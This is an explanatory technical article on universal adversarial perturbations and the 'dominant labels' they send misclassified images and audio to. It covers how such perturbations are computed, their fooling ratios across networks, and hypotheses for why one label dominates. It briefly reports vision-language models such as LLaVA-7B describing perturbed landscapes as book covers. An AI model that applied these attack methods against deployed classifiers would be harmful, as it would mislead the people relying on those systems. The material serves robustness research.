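# Dominant Labels and Universal Adversarial Perturbations as Features

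## What is a universal perturbation, and what would it mean for one to be a feature?

A universal adversarial perturbation is a single small pattern of pixel changes that makes an image classifier change its label for almost any image the pattern is added to. The pattern is usually too faint for a person to notice, and an attacker computes it once, without knowing which images it will be added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues first demonstrated such patterns in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), on networks that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They also noticed that the networks mostly assigned the mislabelled photographs to a few classes, which they named dominant labels. Later experiments found that when a network is shown the pattern by itself, it often puts it in the same class as the images the pattern causes it to mislabel. Some researchers concluded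 that the pattern is a feature of that class and that the photograph underneath acts as noise. How far they are right depends on the definition of a feature, and researchers use several.

### The classifier and the perturbation

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel brightness values, $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$, and computes one score for each class. These scores form the logit vector. The softmax then turns them into probabilities without changing their order, so the predicted label $\hat{k}(x)$ is the class with the highest score. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and most analyses discard the other 999 scores. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* that these scores also carry information, so they compare whole logit vectors.

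Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that a tiny, carefully computed change to an image can alter its predicted label. Their perturbations were image-dependent: each belonged to one particular image, and attacking another image meant solving a new optimisation problem from scratch. With a universal perturbation the attacker only has to do an addition. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define it as a vector $v$ that meets two conditions:

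$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The condition on the left is the norm budget. Without it, one could trivially solve the problem by pasting an opaque picture of a sea lion over every photograph. The subscript $p$ specifies which norm measures the perturbation's size. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary length of the whole vector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set $\xi$ at 10 for $\ell_\infty$ (on a brightness scale of 0 to 255) and at 2,000 for $\ell_2$. The average ImageNet validation image has norms of about 250 and 50,000 respectively, so either budget is roughly 4% of the image's norm.

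In the condition on the right, $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images and $\delta$ is the share of failures allowed. The probability is called the fooling ratio, and experimenters estimate it as the share of test images whose predicted label changes when they add $v$. The minimum ratio for calling a perturbation "universal" is a convention; Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, remark that no natural cutoff exists. Many vectors can meet both conditions for the same network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five perturbations for GoogLeNet from the same images in different orders, and these were nearly orthogonal to one another, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1.

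The fooling ratio compares the network's new label with its earlier one and ignores the true label. An image that the network misclassified from the start therefore counts as fooled if its label changes, even if the new label is correct. Zhang and colleagues instead describe their ratio as the share of misclassified images, which would also include images that were already misclassified and whose label did not change.

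On CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, random vectors of $\ell_2$ norm 2,000 changed the label of only 10% of the validation images, whereas a universal perturbation of the same norm changed 85%. Most of the effect therefore comes from the vector's direction rather than its size alone.

An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the label at all. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class $t$ beforehand and wants every image to be classified as $t$, so success is measured by the targeted success rate, $\mathbb{P}(\hat{k}(x+v)=t)$. The same perturbation can score very differently on the two measures. When Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations towards the class "sea lion", the one for AlexNet changed the label of 90.5% of images but sent only 49.4% to "sea lion", so about two in five images went to some other class. On VGG-19, a deeper network, the figures were 92.7% and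 72.3%. How far a targeted success rate exceeds chance also depends on the number of classes. A rate of 10% is a hundred times chance with 1,000 classes, but equal to chance on the ten-class version of ImageNet that Park and colleagues use.

### Two ways of computing one

The original algorithm adds up small steps. It starts from $v = 0$ and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current $v$ already changes the label of image $x_i$, the algorithm moves on. If not, it looks for the smallest extra vector that pushes $x_i + v$ across the nearest boundary between two classes:

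$$\Delta v_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{k}(x_i+v+r) \neq \hat{k}(x_i)$$

Finding an exact solution is infeasible for a deep network, so the algorithm uses DeepFool, a method that treats the boundaries near the image as flat, steps towards the closest one, and repeats until the label changes. The algorithm adds the resulting step to $v$, shrinks the sum if it exceeds the norm limit, and moves to the next image. It makes several passes over the training images and stops once the fooling ratio on them is high enough. With only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, the resulting pattern still changed the label of more than 30% of unseen images on GoogLeNet.

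Most later work replaces this procedure with projected gradient descent on an average loss. The attacker writes down one objective for all images together and improves $v$ by small gradient steps, each computed on a random batch of images, and after each step brings $v$ back within the budget. For an untargeted perturbation the objective, in the form that Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, trace to a paper by Shafahi and colleagues, is to make the network's average error as large as possible:

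$$\max_{\|v\|_\infty \le \xi} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i+v),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the logit vector, $y_i$ is the label that the network predicts for the clean image, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss. For a targeted perturbation, Park and colleagues instead minimise the average loss with respect to the target, $\mathcal{L}(f(x+v), t)$. The same method produces image-dependent perturbations when run on a single image. Park and colleagues chose it so that the two kinds of perturbation they compare would differ only in universality.

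Neither the DeepFool version nor the untargeted loss specifies a label, so any dominant label comes from the network and the images. The objective for a targeted perturbation does specify one, so the result cannot be evidence that dominant labels arise without being specified. Researchers can still use such a perturbation to study how a network responds to a given pattern.

### How well they worked at the start, and since

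The fooling ratios that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented at a conference in 2017 are the usual starting point for comparison. They computed each perturbation from 10,000 training images and tested it on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used the same number of training images, validation set and budget of 10 brightness levels for their 2025 method, which refines the average-loss approach.

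| Network | Original algorithm, 2017 | Refined average loss, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 93.7% | not tested |
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | not tested |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0% | 92.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9% | 93.3% |
| VGG-16 | 78.3% | 98.4% |
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 97.8% |

All six are convolutional networks from the first half of the 2010s or a little after, so the 2025 column doesn't cover newer designs. The 2025 results also show that the 2017 column is not a reliable ranking of robustness. VGG-19 looked like the hardest of the six to fool in 2017 but was among the easiest in 2025, because the early algorithm had not found the stronger patterns.

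### Useful, robust and non-robust features

*A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) sorts explanations of universal perturbations into two families. The first is geometric and based on the shape of the boundaries between classes. The second is based on features, and much of its vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), a paper about image-dependent perturbations.

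Ilyas and colleagues work with two classes, which they label $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature, for them, is any function $f$ from images to real numbers. How furry an image looks could be one, and so could a weighted sum of pixels for which nobody has a name. They scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and call it $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the correct label:

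$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is robustly useful if some positive correlation $\gamma$ survives the worst perturbation from a permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful non-robust feature meets the upper condition and fails the lower one for every $\gamma \ge 0$. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.3 with the label, and a permitted perturbation can shift its value by 0.5 in either direction on any image. The worst case is $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$, so the feature points to the wrong class. If perturbations could shift it by only 0.1, the worst case would be 0.2 and the feature would count as robust. Perturbations can still shift robust features slightly, so an attacked image can pick up a weak trace of another class's robust features. Gabriel Goh called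 this robust feature leakage, and it complicates attempts to show that a signal is purely non-robust.

Whether a feature is robust depends on $\Delta$, so the same feature may be robust under a budget of 2 brightness levels and non-robust under 10. Neither formula involves a network, and usefulness depends only on images and their labels. Networks are relevant because ordinary training rewards any correlation with the label, whether robust or not. For their main evidence, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose new labels matched only the adversarial perturbations in them, and these networks still did well on ordinary test images.

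They concede that the formal definition is looser than the idea behind it. Combining a useful robust feature with a fragile one that predicts nothing would satisfy the formulas for a "useful non-robust feature". They answer that their experiments exclude such combinations, since networks trained on them would not have generalised. They also grant that some adversarial examples do not exploit non-robust features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a stricter test of what counts as a real feature, starting from the expectation that, if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) still uses the term, but adapts the definition to many classes, so that a feature is non-robust if a small perturbation makes it correlate with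 some other class.

### Three senses of "feature"

When researchers call a universal perturbation a feature, they may mean that the network assigns the pattern to a class even when it receives the pattern alone. Zhang and colleagues use this sense in their 2020 paper, where universal perturbations contain features "independent of the images to attack". Testing this requires only the network and the pattern. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) similarly describes dominant features in the perturbation, which make networks certain of the target class at earlier layers, but its measurements come from perturbed images, so they are only indirect evidence about the pattern alone.

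Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, instead treat a feature as a direction in the space of images to which the network responds in a regular way, whatever the starting image. They move many different images along a direction $\hat{d}$ by an amount $s$ and track the score of one class, $F_c(x + s\hat{d})$. For almost any starting image, the score rises along some directions and falls along others. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, one such direction was a mild diamond-shaped striping, and the network classified a deer with the striping added as a frog. Subtracting the striping also raised the frog score, so the direction is not the same as any one pattern along it.

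For Ilyas and colleagues, a feature is a statistic that helps to classify new, unperturbed images. A confident label for an isolated pattern or a steady rise in a class score does not establish that the pattern is such a feature, because both could come from a quirk of one network's weights. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reserves "data features" for properties that correlate with the data distribution. It calls adversarial examples that use no such property "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular trained model.

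A perturbation can be a feature in one sense but not in another, and the published comparisons suggest that this happens in both directions. Zhang and colleagues found in 2020 that image-dependent perturbations behaved like noise to VGG-19 when isolated from their images, yet Ilyas and colleagues used perturbations of this kind to teach networks to classify ordinary images. Universal perturbations show roughly the reverse. Park and colleagues could recognise birds and dog heads in theirs, but networks learned much less from them about new images than from image-dependent ones. The studies used different networks and datasets, so the contrast is not clean, but it is enough to show that a pattern a network classifies as a sea lion may not help anyone recognise sea lions.

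## How strongly do universal perturbations push inputs toward a few labels?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the dominant labels by building a directed graph. They added one universal perturbation to the ImageNet validation images and recorded the labels GoogLeNet assigned. Each class is a node, and an arrow runs from class $i$ to class $j$ if the perturbation moves most images of class $i$ to label $j$. A class has no outgoing arrow if its images spread over many labels or mostly keep their own.

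The graph fell into separate components, and within each component nearly all the arrows pointed to one label. Part of this follows from the rule for drawing arrows. Only one label can receive more than half of a class's images, so each node has at most one outgoing arrow, and classes whose images move to different labels are usually not connected. But the rule would also have allowed hundreds of small pairs or long chains, so it did not guarantee that so many arrows would point to the same few labels.

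The algorithm's objective specifies no label, so the convergence doesn't come from the objective either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, and others later tested this idea.

The graph also suggests that the original image still matters. All the components come from the same perturbation, so something about the images must determine which dominant label each one moves to. The conference poster by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shows part of the graph with sixteen labels, most of them household objects such as pillow, quilt, wardrobe, refrigerator, microwave and plate rack. However, the graph doesn't show what share of a class has moved, because an arrow looks the same whether it is 51% or 99%.

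Waris Radji, an engineering student, repeated the experiment on a smaller scale in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*. Radji adapted VGG-11, a shallower relative of VGG-16, to the 20 classes of the VOC2012 photographs, where it reached 75% accuracy. The original algorithm, run on 1,000 images, produced a perturbation with a fooling ratio of 56%, below Radji's target of 80%. On the whole validation set, the fooling ratio was closer to 40%.

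Radji's graph counts every image that changes label, so its arrows are weighted. A few labels again stood out as large nodes, but there were also strong links within categories, such as between cats and dogs. The 2017 graph's majority rule would have hidden most of these ordinary confusions, so the two graphs are hard to compare. VOC2012 photographs also often contain several objects, and Radji counted only one as correct, so some of the new labels may be correct for another object in the picture. The replication supports the claim that a smaller network also has favoured labels, but it does not report a share for any of them.

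### Shares of inputs and shares of errors

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, put thresholds on both parts of the graph. Suppose there are $K$ classes. For a perturbation $v$, the share of class $i$ that moves to class $j$ is

$$t^v_{i,j} = \mathbb{P}\big(\hat{k}(x+v)=j \;\big|\; \hat{k}(x)=i\big)$$

Class $a$ is an attractor for class $i$ if $t^v_{i,a} \ge \alpha$, where $\alpha$ must be larger than $1/(K-1)$. The value $1/(K-1)$ is the share each other class would get if all inputs from class $i$ were spread evenly over the other classes. An arrow in the 2017 graph is therefore an attractor relation with $\alpha$ just above one half.

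A dominant class draws inputs from everywhere. Class $b$ is dominant if

$$p^v_b = \mathbb{P}\big(\hat{k}(x+v)=b \;\big|\; \hat{k}(x)\neq b\big) \ge \beta, \qquad \beta > \frac{1}{K-1}$$

Vadillo and colleagues offer an alternative definition, in which $b$ is dominant if it is an attractor for at least a share $\zeta$ of the other classes. The lower limit of $1/(K-1)$ is only 9.1% with 12 classes and 0.1% with 1,000, so they require all three thresholds to be at least one third. A perturbation can still have more than one dominant class.

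The formula for $p^v_b$ counts all inputs, including those whose labels the perturbation doesn't change. Many published figures count only the fooled inputs, which can make the effect look much stronger. If a perturbation fools 40% of inputs and 94% of those go to one class, that class receives $0.40 \times 0.94 = 37.6\%$ of all inputs. With a fooling ratio of 20%, the same 94% would be only 18.8% of all inputs, well below the one-third threshold.

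### Twelve spoken commands

Vadillo and colleagues experimented with a small network that sorts short audio recordings into 12 classes: ten command words ("yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop" and "go"), plus "silence" and "unknown". The network has two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it classified 85.5% of the unperturbed test recordings correctly.

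They computed ten untargeted perturbations with an audio version of the original algorithm, using 100 training recordings per class. The perturbations act directly on the waveform and have an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 0.1. This version keeps a step only if the step raises the fooling ratio, but it is not designed to favor any label. All the results below are for test recordings that the network classified correctly without the perturbation.

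"Left" received the most errors in six of the ten runs, "unknown" in three, and "up" in one, where it received 92%. In eight runs, a single class received at least 78% of the errors. In the other two, most errors were split between "left" and "unknown", at 59% and 38% in one run and 45% and 50% in the other.

These are shares of errors, and the mean fooling ratio was only 37.9%. At that ratio, the run in which "left" took 59% of the errors moved about 22% of all inputs to "left". That is less than one third, although Vadillo and colleagues call both classes dominant in such runs. Even a class with 94% of the errors would receive only about 36% of all inputs. The perturbations moved the recordings they fooled very consistently to the same classes, but they did not fool most recordings.

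In the eight runs with a clear dominant class, recordings that already belonged to that class almost never changed label, with fooling ratios between 0% and 2%. Leaving out the dominant classes raises the mean fooling ratio from 37.9% to 41.7%. "Silence" was also hard to fool, with ratios of 11% to 18%, but other recordings were almost never mislabeled as "silence", so a class can be hard to fool without being a common wrong label.

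Vadillo and colleagues then excluded the favoured classes from the optimisation. The algorithm ignored the boundaries of excluded classes and rejected any step that would have pushed the current recording into one of them. The researchers computed ten new perturbations with "left" excluded and ten more with both "left" and "unknown" excluded.

| Barred classes | Class with the most errors (runs out of 10) | Mean fooling ratio | Highest fooling ratio |
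|---|---|---|---|
| None | "left" (6), "unknown" (3), "up" (1) | 37.9% | 46.3% |
| "left" | "unknown" (9), "up" (1) | 34.9% | 37.7% |
| "left" and "unknown" | "up" (7), "right" (2), "go" (1) | 33.8% | 37.5% |

Another class became dominant each time. When Vadillo and colleagues barred both favoured classes, the new dominant class still received between 77% and 95% of the errors, so the concentration does not depend on one unusually vulnerable class. The mean fooling ratio fell by about four percentage points, but the highest fell by almost nine, which suggests that the strongest perturbations benefited from the favoured classes. They barred the classes only while computing the perturbations. When they tested the finished perturbations, "left" still received as many as 20% of the errors in one run.

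### ImageNet, network by network

With 1,000 classes to choose from, the concentration can be even stronger. Ye, Cheng and Huang (2022), in *FG-UAP*, measured it on six convolutional networks and three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches and uses no convolutional blocks. Their method works on the feature vector $h(x)$, the last set of values a network computes before the class scores. It makes the features of the perturbed image point as far away as possible from those of the clean one:

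$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty \le \xi} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{h(x)\cdot h(x+v)}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(x+v)\|}\right]$$

The budget $\xi$ is 10 out of 255 brightness levels. The formula contains no label and does not require perturbed images to resemble one another, so they could all move away from their original features in different directions.

Ye, Cheng and Huang report dominance ratios, the shares of perturbed images that the network assigns to the one, three or five classes it predicts most often. Without a perturbation, each class would receive about 0.1% of the images.

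| Network | Fooling ratio | Top class | Top 3 classes | Top 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 97.8% | 35.2% | 53.7% | 60.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 91.5% | 82.2% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| VGG-16 | 98.5% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| VGG-19 | 97.8% | 93.5% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 51.2% | 82.8% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 95.6% | 86.4% | 91.5% | 93.2% |
| DeiT-Ti | 92.5% | 78.1% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
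| DeiT-S | 83.5% | 63.8% | 72.4% | 74.1% |
| DeiT-B | 85.6% | 79.3% | 80.4% | 81.1% |

These shares are percentages of inputs, so they are much stronger results than similar percentages in the speech study. On seven of the nine networks, one label out of a thousand receives more than 60% of images. On GoogLeNet, the next four labels together add barely two percentage points, whereas ResNet-50 assigns most images to three labels.

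AlexNet is the exception. The perturbation changes nearly every label, but about 39% of the images end up outside the five most frequent classes, so a high fooling ratio doesn't guarantee strong dominance. On DeiT-B, the perturbation fools fewer images, but about 93% of the fooled images go to one class. The transformers are somewhat harder to fool than most of the convolutional networks, but the labels they give fooled images are not clearly less concentrated.

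Ye, Cheng and Huang computed the perturbations from the same ImageNet validation set on which they report results, which could make the figures too favourable. The effect is probably small, because the fooling ratios on the six convolutional networks fell by less than one percentage point when they used only one image per class, 1,000 in all. They did not repeat the dominance measurements on the smaller set.

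### The method matters as much as the network

VGG-19 shows hardly any dominance with other perturbations, although it looks extreme in that table. Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, compared five methods on this network with the same budget. Two of them, GAP (by Poursaeed and colleagues) and NAG, train a separate generator network to produce perturbations. The other three compute the perturbation directly.

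| Method, on VGG-19 | Fooling ratio | Top class | Top 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm, 2017 | 77.8% | 15.7% | 35.0% |
| GAP | 80.1% | 8.1% | 26.0% |
| NAG | 83.8% | 1.6% | 5.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 95.0% | 87.3% | 88.9% |
| Cosine loss of *Dominant Patterns* | 97.5% | 92.9% | 95.5% |

The original algorithm favours some labels, and its top class receives about 150 times the normal share. But even its top five classes receive less than half of the images that fool VGG-19, so the common summary that most misclassified images land in a few classes is too strong for this method and network. Zhang and colleagues' method can run with or without a target class, so its 87.3% would be evidence that a label dominates without being targeted only if this run had no target.

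The 92.9% in the last row needs a similar qualification. Ye, Qin and colleagues looked for a pattern that makes the network give the same output for every image. Their loss rewards similarity between the logit vector for the pattern alone, $f(v)$, and the one for a perturbed image, $f(x+v)$, which pushes images toward a single label without specifying which one. Ye, Cheng and Huang provide better evidence that a dominant label emerges unprompted, because they reached 93.5% on the same network without optimizing for a single label.

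Losses with the same aim can give very different results. When Ye, Qin and colleagues measured similarity by the angle between the two logit vectors, the pattern pulled 92.9% of images into its own class. It pulled in 30.4% when they used the ordinary distance between the vectors, and 9.2% when they used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between probability distributions. A low dominance ratio therefore does not necessarily mean that the network has no strongly dominant pattern, because the optimisation may have failed to find one.

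The training images can also change the result. When Ye, Qin and colleagues recomputed their patterns from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, dominance on VGG-19 fell only from 92.9% to 87.9%. With artificial images of just four classes, it fell to 55.3% on VGG-19 and from 77.5% to 28.1% on DenseNet-121, another convolutional network. On VGG-16, it stayed at about 85% throughout. More varied training images seem to increase dominance, but how much depends on the network.

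NAG has the lowest dominance, and its loss explicitly rewards variety. In *NAG*, Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017) trained a generator to turn random numbers into many different universal perturbations for one network. One part of the loss lowers the network's confidence in its original label. The other part rewards the generator when two different perturbations, added to the same image, produce different network outputs.

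This reward compares perturbations rather than images, so a generator could satisfy it with a hundred perturbations that each have a different dominant label. The comparison gives one number for NAG, the 1.6% in the table, and doesn't show whether it comes from one perturbation or many. If it combines the results of many, each perturbation may still have a strongly dominant label. If it comes from a single perturbation, then a perturbation can fool 84% of images with almost no label dominance.

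### Fewer classes, different classes

Dominance should be stronger when there are fewer labels to choose from. Ye, Qin and colleagues kept the convolutional layers of their ImageNet-trained VGG-19 and trained a new classifier on top for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The perturbation they had computed for the ImageNet version made the new network label 99.99% of images "frog". A perturbation that sends every image to one label cannot have a fooling ratio above $1-q$, where $q$ is the share of images that had that label to begin with. A tenth of the images were already frogs, so the maximum here was 90%, and the measured fooling ratio was 89.5%.

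This share is larger than the 92.9% on ImageNet, but it is only ten times what an even split across classes would give, compared with more than 900 times on ImageNet. The images and the final layers also changed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of classes.

*X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) comes closer to doing so, using CLIP, OpenAI's family of image-text models. CLIP represents images and captions in the same space and has no fixed list of labels. It can classify an image if someone writes a caption for each class and picks the one closest to the image. Researchers can therefore test the same perturbation on the same network with different lists of classes. The paper tested the vision transformer ViT-L/14 with an untargeted perturbation that had a budget of 12 brightness levels and was computed on other image-text models.

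The top class received 87.6% of images on CIFAR-10 ("ship"), 99.2% on CIFAR-100 ("ray", the fish), and 76.0% on a set of German traffic signs (an ice warning). But on Food101, which has only one more class than CIFAR-100, "cheese plate" received only 16.7%. The shares were 30.7% for "cheese factory" on a set of 397 scenes, 18.0% for "jay" on ImageNet, and 9.8% for a Bentley saloon on a set of car models. The number of classes alone clearly does not determine the top class's share, although the datasets differ in their images as well as their labels.

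Similar labels may divide the effect between them. On Food101, the second and third most common classes were "grilled cheese sandwich" and "cheesecake", and the top three together received 43.7% of the images. *X-Transfer Attacks* concludes that such perturbations do not consistently steer the network toward a specific class. This is true across datasets, where the top labels include a ship, a jay and a cheese plate, but within several of the datasets one label plainly dominates. The 18.0% on ImageNet is far below the DeiT figures, but the DeiT perturbations were computed for the network under attack, so the gap is weak evidence about whether image-text training reduces dominance.

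Models that write captions don't choose from a list of classes. *X-Transfer Attacks* gives examples from LLaVA-7B, a language model that receives images through the same CLIP encoder. With the untargeted perturbation added, LLaVA-7B described photographs of a mountain river, a waterfall and a sunset over a palace as book or album covers. BLIP2, which uses a different image encoder, did the same for all three. Three chosen examples don't show how often this happens. LLaVA-7B also still mentioned a river and a building on the first "book cover", so some of the original content had survived.

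## Why does one label dominate, and what decides which one?

One label can dominate even in a linear classifier, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixel values. The linear case is only an illustration, because none of the networks in these experiments is linear. But its arithmetic is easy to follow by hand, and it separates the question of why any label dominates from the question of why a particular one does.

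### A linear illustration

The logit vector of a linear classifier is $f(x) = Wx + b$, where $W$ has one row of weights per class and $b$ is a constant. Adding a fixed perturbation $v$ gives

$$f(x+v) = W(x+v) + b = f(x) + Wv = f(x) + s$$

The shift $s = Wv$ is the same for every image. Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and $s = (+5, -1, -2)$.

| Logits for A, B, C | Label | Logits with $v$ added | New label |
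|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 6, 2) | B | (6, 5, 0) | A |
| (2, 1, 7) | C | (7, 0, 5) | A |
| (0, 8, 1) | B | (5, 7, −1) | B |

The perturbation raises A's score by 6 points relative to B's. This puts A ahead for the image in the top row, where A trailed by 5, but not for the one in the bottom row, where it trailed by 8.

In general, an image can move from class $i$ to class $j$ only if $j$ gains more than it trailed by:

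$$s_j - s_i > f_i(x) - f_j(x) \ge 0$$

The difference in the middle can't be negative, because $i$ originally had the highest score. So images move only to classes with a larger shift than their own. In the example, they can go from C to B or A, and from B to A. Images that start in A stay there, because no class has a larger shift.

Multiplying $v$ by a factor $c$ multiplies the shift by $c$ as well. A then overtakes another class $j$ once

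$$c > \frac{f_j(x)-f_A(x)}{s_A - s_j}$$

This threshold is finite for every image, so a strong enough perturbation moves every input to A. For the image that kept its label, the threshold is 8/6, so a perturbation slightly more than a third stronger would move it too. The same argument works for almost any direction. Reversing the perturbation in the example changes the shift to $(-5, +1, +2)$ and makes C the dominant label. We should therefore expect any strong fixed perturbation to produce a dominant label in a linear classifier.

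Under an $\ell_2$ budget of $\xi$, a perturbation can raise the score of class $a$ relative to class $j$ by at most $\xi\,\|w_a - w_j\|_2$, where $w_a$ is the row of weights for $a$. A class whose weights differ greatly from the others' therefore has an advantage, and so does a class that already scores fairly high on most images. This arithmetic doesn't determine which direction an optimisation will find.

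### What changes in a deep network

In a deep network, the shift $f(x+v) - f(x)$ varies from image to image because each layer's response to the perturbation depends on which units the image activates. The guarantees therefore no longer hold: images of the favoured class can leave it, two classes can exchange images, and a stronger perturbation can lead to a different label. Jetley, Lord and Torr's striping raised the frog score both when they added it and when they subtracted it, which could not happen in a linear classifier.

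Part of the scaling result still holds for networks that consist only of linear layers, max pooling and ReLU units (which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero). As the perturbation grows without limit, its contribution to the logits grows too, while the difference the image makes stays bounded. Barring ties, all images end up with the same label. But this happens far outside the range of valid pixel values, so it doesn't guarantee that one label will dominate at a budget of 10 brightness levels.

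The rule that images of the favoured class keep their label held fairly well in the speech network of Vadillo and colleagues, where recordings of a clearly dominant class almost never changed label. The two runs in which the errors were split between "left" and "unknown" also fit. In those runs, the perturbation changed the label of only 2% and 4% of the "left" recordings, but 15% and 26% of the "unknown" ones. A linear classifier would behave this way if "left" had the largest shift and "unknown" the next largest.

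If the shift varied randomly between inputs, the errors would be spread across many labels. Strong dominance therefore implies that the shift pushes most inputs towards the same class. Published explanations differ on why this happens.

### The size of the regions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, which would make them good targets for a perturbation that has to fool the classifier on most images. Image space has many thousands of dimensions, so one cannot compute the volume of a class region exactly, but one can estimate it by sampling.

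Vadillo and colleagues gave their speech network one million random inputs, each with 16,000 values drawn uniformly from the permitted range of −1 to 1. The network classified all of them as "silence", a class that received practically none of the errors in any of their experiments with universal perturbations. The other eleven classes together therefore probably fill less than about three millionths of the input space. If "region" means a share of that whole space, the hypothesis is wrong for this network.

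The samples are weak evidence about the space near real recordings, though. A uniform random input is a loud hiss, and "silence" is a sensible label for it because it contains no speech. Its $\ell_2$ norm is almost always close to $\sqrt{16{,}000/3} \approx 73$, and its distance from any recording is at least about as large. A universal perturbation moves a recording by at most 0.1. The samples therefore lie more than 700 times further from the recordings than any perturbed input does, and the regions could be divided quite differently near the recordings.

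Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*, tested the hypothesis nearer to the data. Their universal perturbation for VGG-16 had a fooling ratio of 97.4% and caused the network to classify 90.1% of the ImageNet validation images as "brain coral". If a label's share of images reflected its share of space, "brain coral" would occupy more space than the other 999 classes combined, and random noise should often produce that label. Random noise changed the label of 42.7% of the images, but the network classified only 50 of the 50,000 as "brain coral". The validation set contains 50 images of each class, so the noise produced no noticeable excess of that label.

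Their argument assumes that region size is the only cause and that the share of images is proportional to it. They acknowledge that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made neither assumption, so size could still be one influence among several. The noise test is also limited, because random noise is a poor way to find nearby regions in high dimensions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that a random vector needs an $\ell_2$ norm of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical ImageNet photograph, ten times the norm of their universal perturbation, but their formula implies that the nearest boundary is only about 50 away.

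A class can therefore lie very close to almost every image in one shared direction and still fill a negligible part of the space around each image. That distance matters to an attacker, and volume does not measure it. Radji still cited the region-size hypothesis in 2022, but there is good evidence against its literal form.

### Sensitivity to some classes' patterns

Vadillo and colleagues propose instead that the network is more sensitive to the patterns it associates with some classes than to those of others. They began by tracking three quantities while the algorithm built each of their ten unrestricted perturbations: the fooling ratio, the share of inputs that the network assigned to the dominant class, and the network's confidence in that class when it received the perturbation alone. During the algorithm's first pass through the training recordings, the average correlations were:

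- 0.79 between the fooling ratio and the confidence;
- 0.87 between the fooling ratio and the share sent to the dominant class;
- 0.91 between that share and the confidence.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three quantities tend to rise as the perturbation forms, and any two that rise over the same steps will correlate. The fooling ratio and the share of inputs sent to the dominant class also overlap by construction, since most fooled inputs go to that class.

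The follow-up experiment is more informative. Vadillo and colleagues dropped the recordings from the optimisation altogether and looked for a perturbation that the network, receiving nothing else, would assign to a chosen class $t$ with high confidence:

$$\max_v \; f_t(v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_2 \le 0.1$$

Here $f_t$ is the softmax probability of class $t$. The experiment consisted of 100 trials for each of the 12 classes. Each trial started from faint random noise and took 100 gradient steps. The resulting perturbations worked as universal ones when added to test recordings. For every target class, 83% to 96% of the recordings they fooled were classified as that class.

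Perturbations for "left" and "unknown" worked best, fooling 32.6% and 30.3% of recordings on average, compared with 16.9% to 25.5% for the other ten classes. The table shows each class's fooling ratio and the number of runs of the ordinary algorithm, out of ten, in which that class received the most errors.

| Class | Fooling ratio, confidence only | No class barred | "Left" barred | "Left" and "unknown" barred |
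|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 32.6% | 6 | barred | barred |
| Unknown | 30.3% | 3 | 9 | barred |
| Up | 25.5% | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Stop | 25.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 23.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 23.3% | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Go | 23.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Down, off, on, silence, yes | 16.9–22.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

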